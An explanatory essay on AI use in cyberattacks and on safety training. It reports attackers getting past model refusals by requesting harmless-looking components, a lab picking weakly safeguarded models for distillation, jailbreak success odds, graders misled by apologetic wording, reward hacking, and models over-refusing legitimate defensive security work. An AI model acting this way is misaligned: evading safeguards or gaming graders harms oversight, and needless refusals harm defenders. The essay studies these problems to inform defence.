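OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes three groups that used ChatGPT in cyber operations. The first was accounts linked to Russian-speaking criminals. The second wrote in Korean, and the third wrote in Chinese and appeared to be spying on targets that included Taiwan's semiconductor industry. OpenAI reports that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests", but the groups mostly asked for things that an honest programmer might want.

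OpenAI uses the term "gray zone" for requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. When the model refused to write malicious programs for the Russian-speaking group, the group asked for building blocks and probably assembled them elsewhere. Some of these requests required deep knowledge of Windows, while others were for automating chores such as filling in job applications. Each Korean-language account seemed to stick to one subject, such as adapting a browser extension or setting up a private network. Someone who reviewed only one of these accounts might have seen little besides routine programming.

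Some requests were more suspicious than others, such as the Russian-speaking group's requests for code to hide programs from security software and to read passwords saved in a browser. OpenAI describes these outputs as "not inherently malicious", and professional testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems, need such code. But another developer could reasonably refuse these requests, even though its model would then be less useful to testers. How much code falls in the gray zone therefore depends partly on the developer's policy.

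The Chinese-language group shows how better code can mean more harm. Its members discussed the finer points of encrypting their program's traffic, then protected it with a single key that never changed, which any good code reviewer would call a mistake. A model that pointed this out would be giving the same sound advice it would give the makers of a payment app, and would leave the attackers with a better tool. Developers can't solve the problem by counting security as part of quality, because an attacker's program can also be secure.

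### Attacks that models largely carried out

Anthropic's report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involving its models. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the work directly rather than just supplying components.

An espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's programs, and rebuilt any that were caught. Criminals associated with ShinyHunters, a collective known for data theft and extortion, broke into a software provider and took the data of about 200 of its customers. They also copied login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all of this work.

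Smaller groups ran similarly broad operations. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group were undergraduates, yet the group targeted about 50 organisations and kept agents searching for unknown flaws while its members were away. One of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. A French-speaking activist working alone targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14 of them.

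People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic also cautions that autonomy and harm are separate, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

These operations were less ambiguous than a request for a browser extension, but an agent attacking a stranger's network performs much the same tasks as one testing a company's network with its permission. Several of the attackers used publicly available frameworks for automated attacks. According to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attackers are using frameworks originally designed for authorised testing (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An attack becomes easier to distinguish from a test when the attacker tries to sell the data or demands a ransom, which an honest tester has no reason to do, but by then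 the attacker already has the data.

### Do the two companies disagree about uplift?

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. OpenAI mainly assessed whether its models had given the three groups capabilities they could not have obtained from public sources. It found no evidence of this, and described the Chinese-language group's gains as "incremental efficiency". Anthropic looked at speed, scale and depth, and concluded that AI had largely removed well-funded attackers' advantage in labour and tools.

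These conclusions are compatible. Anthropic also says that none of its cases depended on an entirely new technique, and that the attackers relied on familiar methods such as phishing and stolen passwords, though it does report some previously unknown flaws, including one that the French-speaking activist used against at least four websites.

A rough formula shows why the choice of measure matters:

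expected harm ≈ number of targets × chance of success × damage per success.

A new technique mainly raises the chance of success, while speed and scale raise the number of targets. The activist got into a third of the 42 targets. Suppose that without AI the same person could have tried only 6, with the same chance of success at each. They would have broken into 2 instead of 14. AI would have increased the harm sevenfold without supplying anything new, so a measure based on novelty would put the uplift at zero.

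The companies were also describing different periods, and models improved considerably between them. The NCSC's November 2026 account supports both findings. It reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September and said AI had made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent. But it added that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Some of the rise may come from existing attackers switching to AI tools, so it doesn't establish how much the total number of attacks has grown.

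Neither company's cases show how often a model refuses an attacker or how many attackers use one. OpenAI says that "a meaningful share" of threat activity falls in the gray zone, but gives no number. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse". Both accounts also leave out the attackers the companies missed, and a group that asks only for ordinary components is probably among the hardest to notice.

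### How able are the latest models?

Evaluations can provide rates, at least for the tasks they contain. Tests of ability measure what a model can do, often with its safeguards switched off. They need to be kept separate from tests of refusal, which measure whether it will help.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI gave the models the goal of taking control of the research part of the network, and they had to find their own route.

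| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. All 12 runs succeeded, which implies with 95 per cent confidence that the true success rate on this range is above about 78 per cent.

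Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several reasons why a real attack might be harder. The range had automated protection but no human or AI defenders who could respond, and AISI had turned off some Windows security features for technical reasons. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike those of most organisations. A setup mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But a larger budget or a person guiding the models might have improved the results. AISI tested the models' ability and did not measure uplift, meaning how much they would help a human attacker.

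The security company Irregular found smaller but still large gains on real software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to what a model will find difficult.

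OpenAI reached a similar view in its own testing. *Path to Astra* (2026) places Astra at the "Critical" level of the company's safety framework, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. A model qualifies if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because those flaws might have appeared in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it also found and exploited two flaws that were not part of the test.

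### How often do they refuse?

OpenAI also tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI attributes the rise in refusals between the two models to new training techniques aimed at making refusals more robust. Programming ability also rose, which may have helped the later model recognise malicious requests, but AISI's results count against the idea that refusal comes with skill. With their cyber safeguards disabled, the two newer models broke into the network in every completed run.

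A patient attacker could still get past a model with a refusal rate of 91.5 per cent. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, someone who tried 20 of them would have an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and a run of failures might draw attention. OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring to catch what the model fails to refuse.

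A more serious limitation is that the test included only requests OpenAI forbids, so it does not show what happens when an attacker asks for a component the rules allow, as the groups in the 2025 report did. OpenAI gives a partial answer in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model's safety document, which describes training the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. This bases the decision on what the company knows about the user rather than on the text of the request.

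### A laboratory that chose weaker safeguards

One case in Anthropic's report suggests that added safeguards can change what a determined and well-resourced user does. Zhipu, a Chinese laboratory, wanted to copy the cyber skills of leading American models before it released GLM 5.3. It tried to do this by distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Its researchers made practice challenges from public records of software flaws and tried to collect the American models' solutions.

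Zhipu first targeted Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up after Fable's cyber safeguards degraded the results. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American laboratory's leading model. Anthropic says they switched specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

Someone who wants to copy cyber skill would presumably prefer a more capable model, so Zhipu's decision to abandon Fable is evidence that the safeguards made a difference beyond what quality training had done. But this is only one case, reported by the company whose safeguards it makes look effective, and the safeguards moved the copying elsewhere without ending it. Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or its Mythos models, which is consistent with the safeguards making a difference, but the general public has no access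 to Mythos, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, also transfers skills without refusals. Anthropic warns that its safeguards do not carry over when another laboratory trains a model on Claude's answers. In Anthropic's experiments, such a model could gain dangerous cyber abilities even when the answers contained little about the subject. This is a problem for proposals to leave cyber knowledge out of training data.

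Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, also limit what safeguards can achieve. AISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the most capable of these models at cyber tasks. It trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. An attacker refused by a closed model can wait for an open one to catch up. Safeguards on a closed model may therefore give defenders only a few extra months, which are useful if they repair flaws in that time.

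### What defenders gain and what refusals cost them

Models are already helping with those repairs. In an AISI experiment, a model found a way for an ordinary user of a computer system to reach other users' work and data. The route combined five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it cost less than £150 in model use. AISI notes that finding such flaws takes skills similar to those it measures on its cyber ranges, so a model that had lost the ability to attack those ranges might also have missed this flaw.

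Software makers are repairing flaws at a record rate. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in October 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre credits AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. At the start of November, experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit them.

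Some defensive work is less useful to an attacker. A machine-checked proof, a mathematical argument that a computer has verified step by step, can show, within stated limits, that a program cannot fail in a particular way. Here a quality test does measure safety, because passing it means that a certain kind of flaw is absent. But an attempted proof may fail because the program has a flaw, and learning about that flaw would also help an attacker.

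Defenders may still benefit less than attackers. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). For example, a hospital that lets an agent change its systems has to worry about breaking them, whereas an attacker may not care. Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone installs the fix.

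Refusals also make defenders' work harder. The public version of Astra can review code and write patches, but it refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A defender with 50 suspected flaws therefore loses one of the best ways to find out which are real. OpenAI plans to give more defenders access to the restricted abilities over time. It expected the safeguards at launch to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" and warned that they might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some that don't appear to involve security.

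*Path to Astra* gives no figure for how often this happens or how many repairs it delays. A refusal rate on harmless prompts would be only a start, because a refusal that delays a defender by five minutes matters much less than one that leaves a serious flaw open for a month. A better test would be to give two teams of security staff the same faulty software, with one team using the public model and the other the unrestricted version, and count the flaws each team repaired in a week.

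## Does adding a separate harm score to the reward solve the problem?

A separate harm score works well when the grader that assigns it, usually another language model, detects the harm, but it makes no difference when the grader labels an expert harmful answer as safe. Reward models trained only on preferences for helpful answers nearly always score harmful answers above refusals, so a second score is the most direct remedy. OpenAI and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek have both described how they built one into training.

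### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with a method called safe-completions. OpenAI's earlier training focused on which requests to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the weakness of that approach with two versions of a technical question about fireworks. Both ask for the same information, but one sounds more suspicious. The earlier model o3 refused the suspicious version and answered the other in full. Safe-completions training therefore focuses on whether the answer is safe.

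The training has two stages. First, a model writes example answers while consulting OpenAI's safety policy, and a second model discards the unsafe ones. The model in training learns to imitate the rest without seeing the policy. The examples include full answers, answers that give only general guidance, and refusals that suggest an alternative.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers and training moves it towards those with high rewards. One grader scores each answer for helpfulness, *h*, and another scores it for safety, *s*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

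*r* = *h* × *s*.

An answer that complies fully with the policy gets a safety score of 1, one with a severe or definite violation gets 0, and one with a minor or borderline violation gets a score in between. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or, indirectly, by explaining a refusal clearly and offering something useful instead.

The table uses invented scores for three possible answers to a harmful request. Its last column shows the result of adding the scores instead, with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

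| Answer | *h* | *s* | *h* × *s* | 0.7*h* + 0.3*s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert harmful answer | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.665 |
| Bare refusal | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Safe alternative | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Adding a harm score to the helpfulness score lets quality make up for harm, so the harmful answer gets a much higher reward than the refusal. It would also outscore a safe alternative with a helpfulness score below about 0.52. Multiplying the two scores instead gives the harmful answer a reward of zero, however good it is.

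The weights come from an experiment at Meta, reported in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). However, the experiment applied each reward to its own set of prompts and did not add both scores for one answer. It also tested a third reward, which predicted whether a user would react to an answer with a heart. This reward raised the rate of heart reactions by up to 28 per cent, but safety scores fell. Users seldom send hearts when a model refuses a request, so the reward sometimes penalised justified refusals.

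Another approach is to set a limit on harm and make the model as helpful as possible within it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) sets a strict limit during training so that the finished model is more likely to pass a final safety test. A separate model estimates the harm, so this method also depends on that model recognising it.

### When the safety score is wrong

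If the grader mistakenly gives the expert harmful answer a safety score of 1, the answer's reward rises from 0 to 0.95, which is its helpfulness score. It would have received the same reward if the developer had not added a harm score. The answer now has a higher reward than the safe alternative, so training moves the model towards it.

Occasional grading mistakes do little damage because training averages over many answers. If the grader passes a fraction *e* of the harmful answers of some kind and gives the rest 0, their average reward is 0.95*e*. This exceeds the safe alternative's 0.6 only when *e* is above 0.63. If the only alternative were a bare refusal, the harmful answers would have the higher average reward once *e* passed 0.11. Rewarding useful alternatives therefore lets the method tolerate about six times as many random mistakes.

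Mistakes that cluster on one kind of answer are much more serious. Suppose 95 per cent of harmful requests are crude and 5 per cent are polite, and the grader catches every harmful answer to a crude request but none to a polite one. It is right 95 per cent of the time, yet it trains the model to help everyone who asks politely. The safety filters that missed all 250 romance scams failed in the same way.

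When harm depends on how a text is used, as with the courteous email about an unusual payment, a score of 1 may be correct. The reward is then again just the helpfulness score, and grading the text more accurately would not change that.

### What OpenAI measured

Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, two models that differ in many ways besides their safety training. They also ran a controlled experiment with two versions of a smaller model that differed only in whether they learned to refuse or to give safe completions. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, and a reasoning model graded the answers.

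GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3 did, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. In the controlled experiment, safety also improved on dual-use prompts but stayed about the same on malicious ones. It fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity, although Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe. The method itself therefore seems to help most with dual-use prompts, and other changes may explain much of GPT-5's improvement on malicious ones.

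Unsafe answers also became less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7 per cent of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's. One would expect this if the reward falls as violations become more severe.

A model trained against a grader may learn to satisfy the grader without becoming safer, so OpenAI also used human reviewers. Three to five of them compared the answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90 per cent of GPT-5's answers safe and 85 per cent of o3's. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90 per cent of answers safe with safe-completions and 87 per cent with refusal training. These modest gains suggest that the improvement was not just a product of the automatic grader. However, OpenAI chose reviewers for their good record on office-type tasks,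 so the reviewers may have missed harm that only a specialist would notice.

About two-thirds of the 9,000 prompts concerned illegal activity, including cybercrime. Another 10 per cent fell into a category that covered attempts at harmful political influence, personal data and defamation. There are no separate results for fraud, persuasion or cyber offence, so the evidence that the method works in these areas is indirect.

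### Filing each request under safety or helpfulness

DeepSeek used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety when training R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers, and an earlier DeepSeek model had compared each pair four times. The safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team clarified its descriptions of training data and safety in response to peer reviewers.

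DeepSeek did not multiply the two scores. It assigned each general query to either a safety set or a helpfulness set, and the set determined which reward applied:

*r* = *s* for a query in the safety set, and *r* = *h* for a query in the helpfulness set.

If a harmful request ends up in the helpfulness set, its answers get no safety score, so even a perfect safety model would not help. With the invented scores above, the expert harmful answer would get 0.95, the safe alternative 0.6 and the refusal 0.1. Harmful requests that sound ordinary, such as a polite request for a bank-style email, are the most likely to end up in the wrong set. DeepSeek does not report how many requests it misfiled.

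On DeepSeek's own test of 1,120 questions, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2 per cent of the time, compared with 17.6 per cent for V3, which started from the same base model. The gap was wider on questions about illegal activity, at 28.9 per cent against 17.3. The two models' training differed in several ways, so misfiled requests may have played no part in the gap. But DeepSeek warns that better reasoning lets R1 produce more workable harmful plans, which is the danger of rewarding competence.

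An external filter reduced R1's unsafe answers to 8.5 per cent. It checks the user's query against a list of keywords and sends only matching conversations to V3 for review. A fraudster who avoids the listed words might never trigger that review.

Other researchers still choose the reward by type of prompt. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) found that separate rewards gave a better balance of safety and refusals than a single preference reward. But it grouped ambiguous prompts with the harmless ones and rewarded the model for completing them. Its safety scores came from OpenAI's Moderation API, which flagged none of the tax scams in the test by Gressel and colleagues. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also chooses the reward by whether the prompt is labelled harmful or benign, and for benign prompts it aims only to avoid needless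 refusals.

A fairly simple remedy for misfiling is to keep a safety score in both rewards. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) does this by scoring answers to benign prompts for safety, usefulness and honesty, and combining the scores so that high safety can't make up for low usefulness. A harmful request misfiled as benign then still gets a safety check, although the check can fail if the grader doesn't recognize that kind of harm.

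### A test on propaganda

The most relevant experiment on persuasion used labelled examples to train a model away from propaganda. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) first built a classifier to recognise propaganda articles, using training data that included news articles labelled by three experts. They used other classifiers to detect five techniques in each sentence: name-calling, emotionally loaded language, appeals to fear, appeals to national or group feeling, and exaggeration. They dropped a sixth, casting doubt, because the classifier agreed poorly with human experts on it.

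Three language models were then given the main claims of news articles and asked to write propaganda. The classifier flagged 99 per cent of the articles by GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 and 77 per cent of those by Llama 3.1. When GPT-4o was told in advance not to produce propaganda, the classifier still flagged 99 per cent of its articles.

To change Llama 3.1 itself, the researchers made pairs of articles on 1,000 claims. Both articles in a pair covered the same subject, but only one was propagandistic. Llama wrote one article in each pair, and the other came from a news site.

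The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the accepted articles, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of accepted and rejected articles, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). ORPO combines the other two by adding a penalty to SFT when the rejected article is too likely compared with the accepted one. They tested each version by asking it for propaganda on 250 new claims.

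| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles flagged as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

All three methods reduced propaganda substantially. With 250 articles per version, the difference between 10 and 14 per cent could be chance, but the ORPO articles also used significantly fewer techniques than the SFT articles. The classifier flagged 14.4 per cent of the articles that the original Llama wrote when asked for non-propagandistic text, so the two best results are about as low as one could expect on this measure. Two experts read 50 of the ORPO articles. One found 49 free of propaganda, and the other found all 50 free of it.

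The result shows that a label for harm can change how a model writes about the same claim. But the labels mostly captured a heavy-handed style. Before fine-tuning, all three language models used more loaded language and exaggeration than human propagandists did, so there was a lot of obvious rhetoric to remove. Jose and colleagues did not measure whether the new articles changed fewer minds. An accurate but misleading text, such as the earlier list of illnesses after vaccination, would probably contain none of the five techniques.

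The classifiers also made mistakes on honest writing. They flagged a message of prayer for "our state" after an earthquake as an appeal to group feeling, and they flagged an insult quoted by a reporter as name-calling. A reward based on them could make a model worse at reporting disasters or quoting angry people. The final test used only requests for propaganda, so it does not show whether the fine-tuned models could still write a forceful case for a good cause.

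### How reliable are automatic graders?

There is some direct evidence that automatic graders underrate harm in dual-use answers. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) built 115 sets of prompts, each containing a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade the answers of 20 models. As a check on the grader, four computer science students rated the harm in answers to 120 prompts on a scale from 0 to 3.

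The grader's ratings averaged 0.08 points lower than the students' on benign and malicious prompts, but 0.71 points lower on dual-use prompts. The students also disagreed more with one another on dual-use prompts, and none was described as a specialist in the subjects, so their average may not be right. Still, a consistent bias doesn't cancel out over many examples the way disagreements between raters tend to. If a safety score used in training had the same bias, it would be most lenient on the requests where OpenAI's method is meant to help most.

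Graders also disagree about which requests are safe, which matters for any system that classifies requests as DeepSeek's does. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six language models sort requests into safe, dual-use and unsafe. Depending on the model, between 13 and 81 per cent of 300 requests about automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance were labelled safe. For 56 requests about more obvious harm, such as violence and crime, the share was at most 7.1 per cent. Some of these models were small or fairly old, and stronger ones may agree more.

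Superficial wording can also mislead a grader. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 language models as judges of which answer was safer. Apologetic phrasing alone could shift the models' preferences by up to 98 per cent. Larger models were not consistently harder to mislead. Combining the verdicts of several models reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Reinforcement learning makes such weaknesses worse because it rewards any answer that scores well, including one that exploits a grader's mistake, a problem known as reward hacking. In one of DeepSeek's training runs, the score from the helpfulness model kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. Partly for this reason, the company used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. At Meta, a model learned to end conversations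 with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to attract heart reactions. A safety grader that treats an apology as a sign of a safe answer could similarly teach a model to apologise before giving harmful help.

### What would a better grader need?

A grader needs a written policy that defines harm by what an answer lets someone do. The test in OpenAI's policy on illegal activity is whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". The policy allows a broad overview of common methods of car theft, for example, but no detailed guidance. If the user states a harmful purpose, the model should withhold even information it would otherwise give.

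An answer can be unsafe even when it leaves out the details. Uppaal and colleagues found that when models kept to a dual-use topic but answered in general terms, the grader judged 58 per cent of the answers unsafe, slightly more than the 52 per cent for direct answers. It judged 19 per cent unsafe when models turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that. The models chose how to answer each prompt, so the general answers may have gone to riskier requests. Still, a general account of why a fraud works can be enough for someone able to fill in the steps, and a policy that treats every overview as safe would miss such cases.

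Different fields need different rules. For cybersecurity, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging a request by five properties: how much it contributes to an attack, how much damage the attack could do, how technically complex the task is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users would ask for it. The last two make the policy account for how a refusal could harm defenders and other legitimate users. For persuasion, the rules should cover deception as well as tone. The standards for DeepSeek's external filter forbid exaggerated, emotional language that incites panic or anger, but a calm but misleading article could comply.

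A severity scale lets training distinguish a small lapse from a dangerous one. OpenAI's evaluation used four levels that combine how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. But a scale can also reward a partly harmful answer more than a safe one. With the product formula, an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.95 and a safety score of 0.7 gets a reward of 0.665, while the fully safe alternative gets 0.6. The developer therefore has to set intermediate safety scores low enough that a borderline answer gets less reward than a safe one.

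Specialists are needed where the harm is technical, but they are slow. At the pace of the doctoral candidates in the study by Li and colleagues, labelling as many prompts as DeepSeek did would take about 156,000 hours. Specialists could instead check a random sample of answers that the automatic grader had passed as safe in one area, such as network security. Checking 200 answers would take about 294 hours. If they found none harmful, the true share of harmful answers among all those passed in that area would be below about 1.5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. They could also score practicality and novelty separately, since the specialists in Li's study often disagreed about overall harm.

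### Refusals of honest work

Security professionals have good reason to object that training against harm also blocks legitimate work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests to language models from a competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2 per cent of them. They refused 34.3 per cent of requests to analyse malicious software and 43.8 per cent of requests for help with system hardening, or making a system harder to attack.

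Models refused 30.5 per cent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of other requests. Saying that the work was authorised seemed to increase refusals. Models refused 21.8 per cent of requests that mentioned authorisation, but 13.7 per cent of the same requests after the researchers removed the mention. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to associate such statements with attackers, who often falsely claim authorisation.

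These figures probably overstate the problem for current models. The three models in the study date from 2024, before safe-completions, and the researchers counted vague or incomplete help as a refusal. Refusal rates also ranged from 6.6 per cent for Llama 3.3 to 19.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so developers had some control over them.

The product formula discourages needless refusals, because a bare refusal earns only 0.1 even when it is perfectly safe. A full answer to a defender earns 0.95 if the grader correctly rates it as safe. In OpenAI's controlled experiment, safe-completion training made safe answers slightly more helpful on both benign and dual-use prompts. So a separate harm score doesn't necessarily make a model less useful on average.

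But the average doesn't show the cases where only the restricted answer meets the user's need. A defender who needs a proof-of-concept exploit, for example, gets little use from general advice about patching, even if a grader rates that advice 0.6 for helpfulness.

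## Can dangerous knowledge be left out of the training data?

Developers can keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing documents that contain it from the training data. In experiments, this has worked well for specialised facts about biology, with little harm to the model's other abilities. It looks less promising for persuasion, fraud and cyber offence because they rely on general skill in writing and programming. Hardly anyone has tested it in those areas.

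### Filtering by subject or by intent

Instead of filtering by quality, a developer can filter by what a page is about, or by what its author was trying to do.

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) combine the two. They sort web pages into three groups. Safe pages have nothing to do with harm, topical pages discuss it neutrally or to prevent it, and toxic pages promote it or help someone cause it. "Toxic" here covers more than the rude or threatening language that toxicity classifiers look for. Under illegal activities, for example, a tutorial on ethical hacking (attacking a system with permission, to find its weaknesses) is topical, and a detailed guide to financial fraud is toxic.

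The topical label matters for expert text because so much of it discusses harm for a good reason. With only two labels, a developer would have to group the hacking tutorial with either the fraud guide or the recipes and football reports. In the web collections that Mendu and colleagues examined, 3.4 to 10.6 per cent of pages were topical and 2.1 to 4.1 per cent were toxic, so a filter that discarded both would lose far more text than one that discarded only the toxic pages.

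But the tutorial teaches the same techniques whatever its author intended, so a filter based on intent leaves them in the training data. A filter based on subject removes them, but defenders lose them too.

Intent is also hard to judge. Mendu and colleagues had two experts label 491 pages, then compared their labels with GPT-4o's. The model found 77 per cent of the toxic pages about illegal activities, though there were only 21 of these. It found 57 per cent of the toxic pages in a category covering disinformation and political radicalisation. As with FineWeb-Edu, a small classifier then learned to copy the large model's labels, and it adds its own mistakes to GPT-4o's.

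### How Deep Ignorance removed a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data by subject to test whether this would keep a model from learning biology relevant to weapons. They used WMDP-Bio, a public test with questions on related but harmless biology, as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge.

Their filter has two stages:

1. A blocklist of technical terms, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the stand-in subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms pass without further checks, and over 91 per cent of the training documents did.
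2. A classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, which reads the rest and judges whether they really concern the subject.

The blocklist is crude, but it takes very little computing to run, and it means the classifier doesn't have to check most of the text. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on filtered and unfiltered text. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9 per cent in the final phase. A milder filter used the classifier in the final phase and removed about 5 per cent of the documents there.

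When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance on the stand-in questions. Filtering also lowered their scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but by less than the best post-training method did. Multiple-choice scores can overstate what a model knows, since always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent on the original test. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They found that filtering did not lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

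O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were hard to tamper with. A few hundred steps of further training usually undo the safeguards that developers add to open-weight models after pretraining. The filtered models were trained on 305 million tokens of the removed kind of text, over 10,000 steps, and resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with post-training safeguards could.

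Models trained on filtered data still did well on questions when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer. A model that can search the web could therefore look up much of what it never learned, although O'Brien and colleagues note that the person using it could do the same.

The filter also removes a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier caught 98 per cent of its targets, only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were targets. At those rates, removing 9,800 of 10,000 target documents means losing about 12,500 others. That loss may not matter for a general chatbot, but it might matter to a biologist using the model.

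### Removing words instead of documents

Removing only the relevant passages, instead of whole documents, keeps more harmless text. An article about farming might contain one sentence on vaccines, and a document filter has to keep or drop the whole article.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained a classifier to label each token separately. They chose medicine as the knowledge to remove and tried to preserve related subjects such as biology. The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" may be a medical term in one sentence and a computer security term in another. They then either replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder or left them visible without training the model to predict them.

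They measured the effect as a slowdown in training, meaning how many times as much computing a filtered model needs to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 times when they removed whole documents and over 7,000 times when they replaced tokens. Both figures rose with the size of the model. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on subjects further from medicine.

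Restoring the medical ability took 13 times as many tokens of further training after token replacement as after unlearning, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. It took only 1.5 times as many after document filtering, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and post-training methods, so I would not rely on any single figure to judge how durable document filtering is.

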